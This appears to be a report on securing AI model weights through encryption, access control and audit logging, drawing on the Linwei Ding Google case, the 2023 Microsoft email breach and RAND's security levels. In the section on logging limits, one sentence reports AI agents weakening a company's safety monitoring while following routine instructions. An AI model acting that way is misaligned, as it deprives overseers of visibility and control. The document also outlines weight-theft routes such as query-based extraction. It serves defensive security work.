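The size of a checkpoint is harder to disguise. If Ding's 14,000 pages averaged 200 kilobytes each, they totaled 2.8 gigabytes, about 1/700 of the example 2-terabyte model. An alarm on large transfers might catch a thief who sends out the weights all at once but miss one who takes documents like Ding's. Training code, training notes and a 32-byte data key are also small enough to take the way he took his files.

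AU-12 requires systems to generate audit records, and Google's seem to have done so. The history of Ding's uploads went back to May 2022, and prosecutors used activity logs at trial. According to The Wire China, the logs showed that Ding uploaded a product video in August 2023 and that an executive at a Chinese investment firm opened it three days later. Other companies may have fewer logs to search, since FedRAMP's version of AU-12 exempts components that can't produce them and some cloud providers have charged extra for the most useful logs. Those charges mattered in the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email.

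AU-12 is also limited to the organization's own systems. Ding downloaded the files from his personal account to his personal computer without using his work laptop or Google's corporate network. The FBI used a search warrant to examine the personal accounts. The last useful record a developer has of a theft is therefore usually the one made as the data leaves its systems.

### Whether the records were reliable

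AU-9 requires an organization to protect its logs, and the tools that produce them, from unauthorized access, modification and deletion. Google's upload records survived for 19 months and were good enough to use in court. No public account describes Ding trying to alter the records, so their survival is only weak evidence that Google's protections would have stopped him.

To protect logs from tampering, companies commonly send each record immediately to a separate system that accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The logging software can also chain the records together with hashes, short fingerprints computed from data. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so changing record 500 also changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in record 501. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash. To detect this, the company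 can send the latest hash to another team every minute and compare the log with those copies.

These measures only show that nobody has changed a record since the system wrote it. Google's badge records were misleading from the start. The badge reader correctly logged that Ding's badge was used to enter the building on 4 December, but Ding was in China.

AU-10, on non-repudiation, is meant for this problem. It requires irrefutable evidence that a particular person, or a process acting for that person, performed an action. A badge scan proves only that someone had the badge. Google's cameras recorded who scanned it, but nobody checked the footage until 29 December.

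A digital signature is stronger evidence of who read a checkpoint than a badge scan. The researcher's hardware key signs the request, and the storage service keeps the signature with the record. An administrator who lacks the key can't forge the signature afterwards. However, the researcher could lend a colleague the key and its PIN, as Ding lent his badge. A key that needs a fingerprint is harder to lend, but someone could still force or trick her into using it.

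Attribution mattered less for Ding's uploads because his lawyers did not deny that he made them. One lawyer told the jury, "Yes, Linwei took notes." The defense disputed his intent and whether the documents were trade secrets.

Google compared badge records with the network addresses of employee logins, and sent its security team an "Impossible Location Signal" when the two put someone in different places. Scanning Ding's badge in California while he worked from China could have triggered this alert. But if he made his connection appear to come from the US, the badge scan would have supported that false location. Prosecutors did not state in the indictment whether the alert went off.

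They also wrote that Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China, but they did not explain how Ding uploaded files from there on 2 December. Google may not have known where he was, or the limits may have allowed the upload.

### Whether anyone looked in time

AU-6 requires an organization to review its audit records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, at a frequency it chooses. FedRAMP's earlier Rev5 baseline required a review at least weekly. A company that reviewed its logs every week would have had 83 chances to notice Ding between his first upload and the search on 29 December 2023.

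Google used automated tools and human analysts to regularly review its database of badge scans, network addresses and logins, but it apparently was not checking for the pattern of Ding's uploads. Uploading to Google's own cloud services may have helped him avoid detection, because such transfers are routine at Google.

The most serious failure was probably on 8 December, when the investigator accepted Ding's explanation for sending files to a personal account and closed the case. The history that Google used to expose him three weeks later already existed. Google could have suspended him before he downloaded the files to his own computer if it had searched that history then.

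AU-6 includes adjusting the level of review when the risk changes, and a developer could do this with a fixed rule. For example, any unapproved transfer to a personal account could trigger a search of everything that employee has read and sent, as far back as the logs go. Someone else should check the employee's explanation against the results. This search takes hours, while a rule to detect the same behaviour across all employees takes much longer to develop and produces more false alarms.

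### A record for one read of a checkpoint

A log of checkpoint reads has to support the same kind of search. Suppose a researcher has approval to use the example model on the evaluation cluster for eight hours. Her job reads one of the 29,803 encrypted pieces, and the storage service writes this record:

| Field | Example value | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | Read of a stored object | AU-3 |
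| Time | 18 November 2026, 02:14:07 UTC | AU-3 |
| Place | Checkpoint storage, gateway 3 | AU-3 |
| Source | Machine 117, evaluation cluster | AU-3 |
| Human identity | Employee 20417, logged in with a hardware key | AU-3 |
| Workload identity | Evaluation job 48213, approved software version 9 | AU-3; the developer adds the software version |
| Object | Example model, piece 17 of 29,803 | AU-3 |
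| Object version | Checkpoint from step 310,000, fine-tuned version 7 | The developer's addition |
| Key identifier | Data key 5C1E, wrapped under key-encryption key 12, version 3 | The developer's addition |
| Purpose | Approval 7731: hacking evaluation, ends 08:00 UTC | The developer's addition |
| Amount read | 67,108,864 bytes | The developer's addition |
| Result | Success | AU-3 |

A developer can require its additions through AU-3(1), the enhancement that covers additional log content. The object version is important because a file's contents can change while its name stays the same. Without the version, an investigator might know that someone took a file named "latest", but not whether it held a half-trained checkpoint or the finished model.

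The key identifier lets an investigator connect the read with the key service's log. If someone later steals data key 5C1E, the developer can also search for every read of a piece encrypted with that key. The record should contain the key's name but not the key itself. A log that contained keys or login tokens would itself be worth stealing, and developers often let more people read logs than weights.

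The system should copy the purpose from the approval instead of letting the researcher type it in for each read. A dishonest researcher can still lie in the original request, but an investigator can compare the stated purpose with what the researcher did. For instance, someone running an eight-hour evaluation of one checkpoint has little reason to read six others.

### Shared accounts and service accounts

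On many systems the record wouldn't identify the person who read the weights. The researcher submits her job, the cluster runs it under a service account called "checkpoint-reader", and the storage service records only that account. If 60 researchers can submit jobs this way, any of them could have read the weights. The cluster's own log may show that eight of them had jobs running at 02:14, but not which of the eight jobs read the weights.

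The developer can restore the link through the short-lived token that the cluster gives each job. If the token identifies both the job and the researcher who submitted it, the storage service can check the token's signature and write both identities into the record.

The job shouldn't be able to fill in the researcher's name itself, because a thief could then enter someone else's. The same method works for an AI agent, whose records should name both the agent and the person who started it.

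Some jobs run without a researcher starting them. For example, a server that restarts automatically reads the checkpoint because of settings that someone approved weeks earlier. The audit record of that read can include the workload identity and the version of the settings, and a separate log can show who wrote and approved that version. If a thief changed the settings so that the server also sent the weights elsewhere, an investigator could trace the record back to that change.

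Administrators sometimes share an account because a piece of equipment supports only one. NIST's enhancement IA-2(5) requires each of them to log in individually before using the shared account. An administrator can log in to a gateway with her own hardware key, and the gateway can then open the shared account without revealing its password. The equipment's log shows only "admin", but the gateway's log shows who was using the account. This method fails if anyone can reach the equipment without going through the gateway.

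### 59.6 million reads or 2,000 key releases

Recording every piece that every server reads produces a large log. If 2,000 servers each load the example model once a day:

2,000 × 29,803 = 59,606,000 read events a day

At 1 kilobyte per record, this comes to about 60 gigabytes a day. Suppose instead that the developer encrypts the whole checkpoint under one data key before upload and logs each time the key service releases that key. Each server needs the key once a day, so the log grows by 2,000 events, or 2 megabytes, a day.

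The difference matters more for reviewers than for storage. If an automatic rule wrongly flags one event in 1,000, the read log produces about 59,600 false alarms a day and the key log produces two. A small team can investigate two properly. But the logs reveal different things:

| What happens | Log of piece reads | Log of key releases |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen account downloads the checkpoint and gets its key | Shows 29,803 reads by that account | Shows one unexpected release |
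| Someone downloads the encrypted pieces but never asks for the key | Shows the reads | Shows nothing |
| Someone takes the encrypted pieces from a backup, then asks for the key | Shows nothing unless the backup system logs reads | Shows one unexpected release |
| An approved server reads the checkpoint twice and sends out one copy | Shows twice the usual number of reads | Shows nothing if the server kept the key |
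| Someone copies the weights from a running server's memory | Shows nothing unusual | Shows nothing unusual |

The level of detail in the key log depends on how the developer arranges its keys. If every piece of the checkpoint had its own data key and each server requested the keys one at a time, there would be as many key releases as reads. With one key for the entire checkpoint, a single release can expose the whole model, and the developer can't tell from the key log how much of it someone read afterwards.

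A practical compromise is to keep the detailed read log for investigations and send reviewers a summary of each load. The summary could list the server, checkpoint, number of pieces, total bytes, and start and end times. That produces 2,000 summaries a day, each of which should match one key release and one server start. A server with 59,606 reads may have restarted, so the system should check the cluster's record of restarts before it raises an alarm.

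Matching events in this way finds thefts that don't show up in totals. A thief who read 300 pieces a day would need 100 days to get the whole model and would add only 0.0005 percent to the daily number of reads, which nobody would notice on a graph. But if only approved servers should read the checkpoint, the first piece that any other account reads is enough to raise an alarm.

### How long to keep the logs

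In memorandum M-21-31, issued in 2021, the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can search them quickly, and for another 18 months in cheaper cold storage. FedRAMP's earlier Rev5 baseline referred providers to the same memorandum for AU-11, the control on retention, and called for at least 90 days of records online. A private research cluster not covered by these rules can set its own retention period.

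Ding's case is a good argument for a long retention period. If Google had kept its logs for only 12 months, the search on 29 December 2023 would have missed everything before 29 December 2022. According to The Wire China, Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents in the first three months, including 55 that the government identified as trade secrets. With only 90 days of logs, Google would have found none of the uploads to the first account, because the last was in May 2023. The 30-month retention period in the federal memorandum would have covered them all.

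For the example model, 30 months of the detailed read log would take up about 54 terabytes, 27 times the size of the model. Compression would reduce this considerably because the records are so similar. The key log for the same period would take up less than 2 gigabytes, so a developer could reasonably keep it for many years.

### What logs cannot do

A log does not block a theft, so a reviewer who reads it afterward can only establish what happened. Having alarms trigger automatic blocks helps, but a false alarm can then interrupt a training run or take down the service that customers use. Developers are therefore likely to reserve automatic blocks for rare and clear events, such as a read by an account that has no reason to access the weights.

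Authorized access is difficult to judge because a thief and an honest colleague may do the same thing. If a researcher loads a checkpoint every day for her work, the record of the day she steals it may look like all the others. Her next actions may reveal more, so the developer could watch for weights moving from the evaluation cluster to another system, or for a job that sends out far more data than its results should contain. Reading internal documents was also part of Ding's job, and Google caught him in December 2023 because of where he sent the files.

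The people who run the logging system can hide their own actions. An administrator might stop logging reads for ten minutes, exclude one account, or flood the log with routine events until it drops some. NIST's control AU-5 requires alerts when logging fails, which helps with sudden gaps. A developer can also use a system that these administrators don't control to record every change to the logging settings. Each storage server can send a test record every minute, with an alarm if one fails to arrive.

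Software with broad permissions can cause the same trouble as a dishonest administrator. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. An agent that can read weights should not be able to change what the system records about it.

### Reasonable measures in trade secret law

The three controls can also help show that model weights are a trade secret. In the US, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A developer suing over stolen weights, or prosecutors in a criminal case, would have to prove that the developer took such measures. Encryption, limits on access, and logs are all evidence that it did.

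In Ding's case, prosecutors pointed to Google's guards and badge readers, two-factor login, monitoring of data transfers, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and staff training. They also alleged that Google let only employees whose work involved the stolen secrets access them. The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, and Ding's lawyer argued that nobody seemed to understand Google's labelling system. In its opening statement, the defence mentioned a cartoon labelled "Confidential", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

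The jury convicted Ding on every count after three hours. In June Chhabria refused to acquit him on the theft counts or order a new trial, and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The outcome suggests that protection can be legally reasonable even if it is uneven and fails to prevent theft. It doesn't show which of Google's measures persuaded the jury, and an appeals court could still disagree with the result.

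Employers make similar arguments in civil cases. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model to his personal storage. It relied partly on a confidentiality agreement he had signed. xAI also alleged that Li deleted his browser history and system logs to hide the copying. The allegations illustrate why a company shouldn't leave the only copy of its logs on a laptop the suspect controls.

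A developer that wants to rely on the controls in court should keep evidence that it followed them. For SC-28, this could be the list of encrypted checkpoints and the results of searches for stray copies. For AC-3, it could be a list of who had access on the day of the theft and why. If all 2,000 employees could read the file, a defence lawyer would raise the same objection that Ding's lawyer did. A written policy that staff routinely ignored could also hurt the company, because it would show that the company knew what protection the file needed.

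The AU-12 records would help to prove the theft, and their dates can affect which crime a court recognises. Chhabria said at a hearing that Ding's theft was complete once he had uploaded the files, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The uploads of trade secrets ended in spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese government bodies came from September to December that year. Chhabria considered it "too great a leap" to assume that Ding had the same intention months earlier, and this gap led to the acquittal on the espionage counts.

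## The 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email as a test of the same controls

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials in Microsoft's cloud. Unlike Linwei Ding, who already had permission to open the Google files he copied, these attackers forged their access with a signing key stolen from Microsoft. The attack did not involve AI, but it is relevant because it is one of the best-documented cases of a state breaking into a cloud provider that serves federal agencies, and because key management, access enforcement and logging all failed. A developer that keeps checkpoints in a commercial cloud relies on the same protections.

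The fullest account of the breach is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft, its main rivals and FedRAMP.

The federal agencies' email service was FedRAMP-certified when it was breached. ProPublica identifies it as Government Community Cloud (GCC), the lower-cost version of Microsoft's government cloud. FedRAMP's marketplace entry, *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*, dates the certification to 20 November 2014 and gives its current level as Class C (Moderate), the same level as OpenAI's government products. Federal Times (2014) reported that Office 365 was the first cloud email service to get FedRAMP approval. The attackers also read personal Outlook and Hotmail accounts, which the certification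 did not cover.

### A signing key from 2016

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a token, a short message that names the user, and signs it with a private key. The mail service checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. Anyone who obtains the private key can forge tokens that pass this check (Microsoft, 2023). The forger never uses the login page, so a strong password and a hardware security key don't protect the victim.

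Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It replaced such keys manually and infrequently, and planned to retire this one in March 2021. But that year, after manual replacement led to a major cloud outage, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It also had no automatic alert for the age of its active keys. The key was therefore about seven years old when the attackers used it.

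Microsoft does not know how the hackers, whom it calls Storm-0558, got the signing key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) offered a probable explanation. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, which included the key. Staff moved this file to the office network to investigate the crash, and the hackers reached it through an engineer's account.

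In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying it had found no such file containing the key. It still thought the key had most likely left the secure system through an operational error. Microsoft had already told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that the original explanation was inaccurate. Its investigators had considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer.

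A consumer key should not have worked for government mail. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts at a single address, for applications that served both. Its software libraries checked that a signature was valid, but not that the key was the right type for the account. The mail developers assumed the libraries made both checks. When they switched to the shared address in 2022, the mail service began accepting consumer keys for business mailboxes.

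With the key and this flaw, the hackers could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They chose 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and Microsoft believes they limited their targets to avoid detection. Their victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

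### Why encryption did not help

No public account suggests that the attackers broke the encryption of stored mail. They did not need to, because the mail service delivers readable messages to anyone it accepts as the mailbox's owner. SC-28 could therefore have worked as intended throughout the breach.

A forged token would defeat the encryption of a checkpoint in the same way, even if one team controlled the storage and another controlled the encryption key. If the storage service and the key service both trust the company's login system, a thief who steals that system's signing key can forge a token for someone who has both permissions.

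Two-person approval has a similar weakness. If the storage service accepts any credential signed by the approval service, a thief with the approval service's signing key can gain access without either person's approval.

Combining client-side encryption with attestation reduces this risk, because the key service then requires evidence that the login system can't produce. A thief with a forged token would also have to run a program on an approved machine or forge the hardware's report.

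### A valid signature from the wrong issuer

AC-3 requires a system to enforce approved authorizations, and nobody had approved consumer keys for government mailboxes. The mail service checked each token but did not check whether the key's owner had the right to issue that token.

At an AI company, this mistake could expose weights even if nobody stole a key. Suppose the company has a production cluster and a test cluster, and each signs tokens for its own jobs. The storage service should accept the job account "checkpoint-reader" only from the production cluster. If it accepts a valid signature from either cluster and then checks only the account name, anyone who can create accounts on the test cluster can name one "checkpoint-reader" and download the weights.

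The developer can test for this flaw by creating tokens that the storage service should reject, such as one from the test cluster, one from the login system for chatbot customers, and one signed with a retired key. An outside assessor needs the developer's help with this test. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tried to recreate the Microsoft attack but could not forge the token because it did not have the key.

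The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers already used protections that Microsoft lacked. Google had redesigned its login systems after a 2009 attack by hackers it later linked to the group behind the 2023 breach. Where possible, Google records every token it issues and checks later requests against that record. Amazon's system signs each request separately, so an attacker can't reuse the signature for a different action. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys.

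These protections would not all be equally useful for weights, mainly because a thief needs so little time to copy a checkpoint.

| Protection | Effect on the 2023 attack | Effect on a forged request for the 2-terabyte checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monthly key replacement | A key stolen in 2021 would have been useless by 2023 | Little help against a newly stolen key, since the copy takes 27 minutes on a fast link |
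| Signing key kept in an HSM | The key could not have leaked in a memory file | The thief has to control a system that can ask the HSM for signatures |
| Check against a record of issued tokens | The mail service would have rejected the forgeries | The storage service rejects the request |
| Separate signing keys for each customer or system | One stolen key would have opened one customer's mail | A key stolen from the office login system does not open the research cluster |
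| Tokens bound to a device | Little help, because a forger can name their own device in the token | The same, unless the storage service also checks a list of approved devices |

Checking tokens against a record is the most direct defence against forgery, and the overhead is manageable. The storage service could check once each time a server loads the model, instead of once for each of the model's 29,803 pieces.

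Binding tokens to devices would have been more useful against an earlier intrusion in 2021, when the same group captured a login token from a Microsoft engineer's infected computer and reused it to enter the company's office network. The engineer had come from a company Microsoft had bought, and the hackers had probably infected the computer before the purchase. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the signing key but has no direct evidence. An AI company that buys a startup should therefore inspect the startup's laptops before connecting them to its own systems.

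### The log that cost extra

The State Department discovered the breach when its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, they received several alerts from a rule they had named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used MailItemsAccessed events, which Microsoft logs when someone reads messages in a mailbox. The forged tokens were in the names of real employees, but the application reading the mail did not normally access it.

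Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal. Staff rated the alert moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft had not noticed the attack. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) stated that the agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed it.

Most customers didn't have this log, because Microsoft included it only in its more expensive licences. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim. The better logging was then turned on, but it recorded only what happened afterwards. Microsoft had not collected the earlier records because Commerce had not paid for them. The company first told Commerce that the hackers had entered on 21 June, but later found from other logs that they had been there since 6 June.

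This gap did not necessarily break the rules on audit records, which don't require a log of every successful read. A developer that rents storage can have the same problem, since some cloud services log reads of individual files only if the customer turns on that logging and pays for it. The developer should turn it on before uploading the first checkpoint, because the service can't log reads that have already happened.

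Paying for the log was also not enough to detect the breach. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analysed the log in detail, partly because it was so large. The State Department, by contrast, had spent three years learning which applications normally read its mail.

Discovering a breach of an email service after a month can still protect future messages, but a month is far too long to leave a theft of model weights undetected. The first known access was on 15 May, 31 days before the State Department noticed. In that time a thief could copy the whole 2-terabyte model at about 6 megabits per second, a rate that many home internet connections exceed. An alarm on unusually fast transfers would probably miss this, so the developer needs an alarm on the first read by an unapproved program.

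Microsoft's analysts realised that something was wrong with the tokens when they could not match the hackers' access to any token in the login system's records. A developer can automate this comparison as another alarm if the storage log includes each token's serial number. A read with no matching login record means either a logging fault or a forged token, and both need immediate attention.

Microsoft also had not kept its logs long enough to find out how the key had been stolen. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the records for as long as each key is in use, plus at least two years. For the 2016 key, that would have meant keeping records until mid-2025.

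### Whether certification failed

In July 2023, US Senator Ron Wyden asked the government to investigate why the outside audits required for FedRAMP had not found Microsoft's mistakes. Wyden (2023) objected that the key was too old, that Microsoft had one "skeleton key" for many customers, and that it accepted tokens signed with a key that should have expired. He also questioned whether Microsoft had kept the key in a hardware security module (HSM), as it advised its customers to do.

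The breach can be read as evidence that certification does not stop a capable state. FedRAMP had certified the mail service more than eight years earlier, yet the service accepted the wrong keys from 2022 until the hackers exploited this. Certification therefore did not show that the agencies' mail was safe from this group.

The breach is weaker evidence that a state can defeat any set of controls. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the attack was preventable and "should never have occurred". Wyden pointed out that Russian hackers had already used a similar method in 2020, when they stole keys and forged Microsoft credentials during the SolarWinds campaign against US agencies. The 2023 attackers were skilled, but they succeeded because of two flaws Microsoft could have fixed, an old key and a missing check.

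A second reading is that the controls were sound but Microsoft failed to operate them. This fits the access failure well, because a mail service that accepts consumer keys for government accounts does not comply with AC-3, even if it is documented as compliant. Microsoft also had strong rules for the staff who ran its production systems, including hardware login devices and temporary permissions. Its policy was that keys should not leave those systems, but one did if Microsoft's leading theory is right.

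The second reading fits the failures in key management and logging less well. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that government security requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance." SC-12 and AU-2 leave the details to the provider, so even an assessor who checked Microsoft's compliance perfectly might have had no grounds to object to infrequent key replacement or missing read logs.

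It is unclear whether assessors ever examined the consumer login system that the stolen key belonged to. A reasonable provider could have left that system out of the assessment, because it threatened government mail only through a flaw that Microsoft had not noticed. An AI company might likewise exclude its public chatbot's login system without knowing that its research storage would accept that system's tokens. Testing the storage with tokens from every login system in the company would reveal the connection.

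Certification still has some value. Once Microsoft blocked the stolen key, the hackers almost immediately tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which the phishing-resistant login that FedRAMP now requires is designed to stop. We also can't infer from one successful attack how many others the controls prevented. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a developer's weights are protected against ordinary password theft, but poor evidence that they are protected against a thief who can forge the developer's own tokens.

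### What Microsoft, NIST and FedRAMP changed

Microsoft replaced its signing keys and moved the consumer keys to the more secure store it already used for business accounts. It updated its libraries to check automatically that a key is the right type for the account, and now prohibits staff from moving crash files out of the production environment. By the time the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft had also stopped reserving detailed security logs for premium customers.

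In November 2023, Microsoft announced a wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Rob Joyce, who had served on the Cyber Safety Review Board while he was cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, credited the company with significant effort to improve its foundations (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). But in January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, had read sensitive corporate email. The group also gained access to some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems.

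NIST has since added IA-13, a control on login systems and tokens, to its catalogue. According to CSF Tools' *IA-13*, one enhancement requires developers to protect the keys behind access tokens, and another requires the system to verify a token's source and integrity before granting access. These enhancements address the two main technical failures in the breach. The page lists no baseline for either, so a developer that wants them for its checkpoint store should write them into its own policy.

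An executive order in January 2025 directed NIST to write guidelines on how cloud providers manage tokens and keys, and the next administration kept that directive, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*. NIST published a draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

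FedRAMP's newer 20x route requires providers to automatically replace keys on a regular basis, which addresses part of the problem with keys. An automated check of key ages would have flagged the 2016 key, provided the consumer login system was in scope. However, the FedRAMP marketplace still lists GCC under Rev5, in which FedRAMP sets no values for SC-12. The Cyber Safety Review Board also wanted FedRAMP to set stronger minimum requirements for logging access to sensitive data, and to make providers give customers those logs at no extra cost. Under both routes, providers still write their own list of events to log.

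FedRAMP initially became stricter with Microsoft after the breach. It had been reviewing GCC High, the company's more secure government cloud, since 2020. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP's interim director ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of staff time, because Microsoft had not supplied diagrams showing where it encrypted data in transit. A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team examined only two of GCC High's many services and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

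FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a report warning of unknown risks. Reviewers had concluded that refusing authorization would disrupt the agencies already using GCC High. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who had served on the Board, told ProPublica that the process was "security theater".

Microsoft disputes this account. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Paul Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed. He argued that GCC High had passed a comprehensive review by agencies, independent assessors and FedRAMP, and that it is still subject to continuous monitoring and annual audits. He added that conditions for fixing remaining problems are a normal part of authorization.

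The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Each agency must therefore read the provider's evidence and ask about its signing keys, and many lack the staff to do so.

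## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

FedRAMP grades a system by how much harm a breach could do to government data. For a developer deciding how heavily to guard a checkpoint, a scale based on how capable an attacker the system can withstand is more useful. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes such a scale, with five security levels from SL1 to SL5. It also lists 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories.

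RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and national security officials. They included an attack in their list of attacks if they found a real case of it or if enough of the experts considered it realistic. They covered only the theft of weights, not tampering. RAND offers the levels as a guide, not as a compliance standard. In March 2026, however, a separate group published a draft standard for SL5, the top level, adapted from NIST's controls.

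### Five levels of attacker

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
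| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, and state resources such as intercepted communications |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND matches each security level, SL1 to SL5, to a category of attacker, OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for "operational capacity". A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker. For SL5, RAND asks only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would stop most OC5 operations.

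Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files, would count as an OC3 insider. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards don't aim to stop sophisticated insiders, so they don't cover everyone that RAND's SL3 does, despite the similar name.

RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, and AI agents have since made some of that labour cheaper. In October 2026, Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. A smaller group may now be able to do work that took ten professionals several months in 2024, so a developer should assume that some attackers can now operate at a higher level on RAND's scale.

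### Encryption, access limits and logging at each level

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows what RAND adds at each one.

| Level | Encryption and keys | Access | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis | Relevant groups of staff only, with ordinary multi-factor login | Which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system | Hardware security keys; weights on servers only | Every sensitive interaction, in a log that nobody can edit |
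| SL3 | Weights and keys on machines not shared with less secure uses | Interfaces that hinder copying; several people approve each full copy | Human review of samples, and automatic detection of anomalies |
| SL4 | Confidential computing, with the key created and kept inside the protected hardware | Special-purpose hardware at every outside connection; a 24-hour wait before changes to interface code | Hardware that prevents edits to the log; an alert for any unfamiliar behaviour |
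| SL5 | Weights on an isolated network or inside HSM-like devices; no way to recover a lost key | Nobody works with the system alone | Nothing new |

SL2 is closest to what most companies would build if they took SC-28, AC-3, AU-12 and their companion controls seriously. Its login rule is stricter than FedRAMP's in that staff must touch their hardware key for every sensitive interaction, or at least for any that comes more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, after the last touch.

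From SL3 upward, RAND concentrates on reducing the number of people and programs that can reach readable weights. It suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them.

Everyone else uses narrower interfaces. For fine-tuning, a researcher could send inputs to the model and get back the results of its final layer without opening the weight file. Security staff have to judge each interface by what someone could do by using it repeatedly. If a function returns a single weight, a program could call it once for every weight and rebuild the model. AC-3 would not prevent this, because the access policy permits each call.

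RAND also calls for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It specifies two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Encryption and permissions don't count as two layers if both depend on the same login system.

At SL4, RAND asks a developer to implement controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, now Class D, but doesn't require a certificate. These controls are one item in a long list that also includes a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with experience of state-level hacking. A Class D certificate is therefore weak evidence that a system has reached SL4, even if the certified environment holds the weights.

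### Which attacks the three controls address

RAND matched its measures to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is more general than the SP 800-53 catalogue, so matching the attacks to SC-28, AC-3 and AU-12 takes some judgement. The number of attacks in each category is in brackets.

| Category | SC-28 | AC-3 | AU-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | No, if the code runs where the weights are readable | Limits what the hijacked program can open | Records its reads from storage |
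| Compromising existing credentials (4) | No, if the account can also decrypt | Limits what the account can open | Records reads under the victim's name |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Only if decryption needs separate proof | No, because this is what the attacker breaks | Can reveal reads with no matching login |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Yes, if someone encrypted the stray copy | Only on routes that enforce it | Only on routes that log reads |
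| AI-specific attacks (5) | No | Limits hijacked AI software, but not imitation by query | Records queries if the developer logs them |
| Crossing into isolated networks, leaked signals and wiretaps (3) | Protects stored files, unless the key leaks | No | Rarely |
| Physical access (7) | Yes, for a stolen drive without its key | No | No |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | No, if the compromised product handles readable weights | Limits what the product can open | Records its reads |
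| Human intelligence, such as bribery (5) | No, if the recruit can decrypt | Yes, through short access lists and two-person approval | Provides evidence, and may deter |

None of the three controls stops an attacker who learns about the model by querying it. Besides imitation, RAND lists extraction, in which the attacker calculates the actual weights from the model's answers. Its experts' views on extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers had already used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the matrix that links words to the model's internal numbers. This is far from the whole model, but they recovered it without accessing the stored file.

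The controls also do little about signals that leak from equipment, such as radio emissions or changes in power use. Many experts thought these channels too slow to carry a whole model, but a thief who already had the encrypted checkpoint would need only the 32-byte key. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with about $3,000 of equipment. The controls would not stop soldiers who took over a data centre and forced the staff to cooperate.

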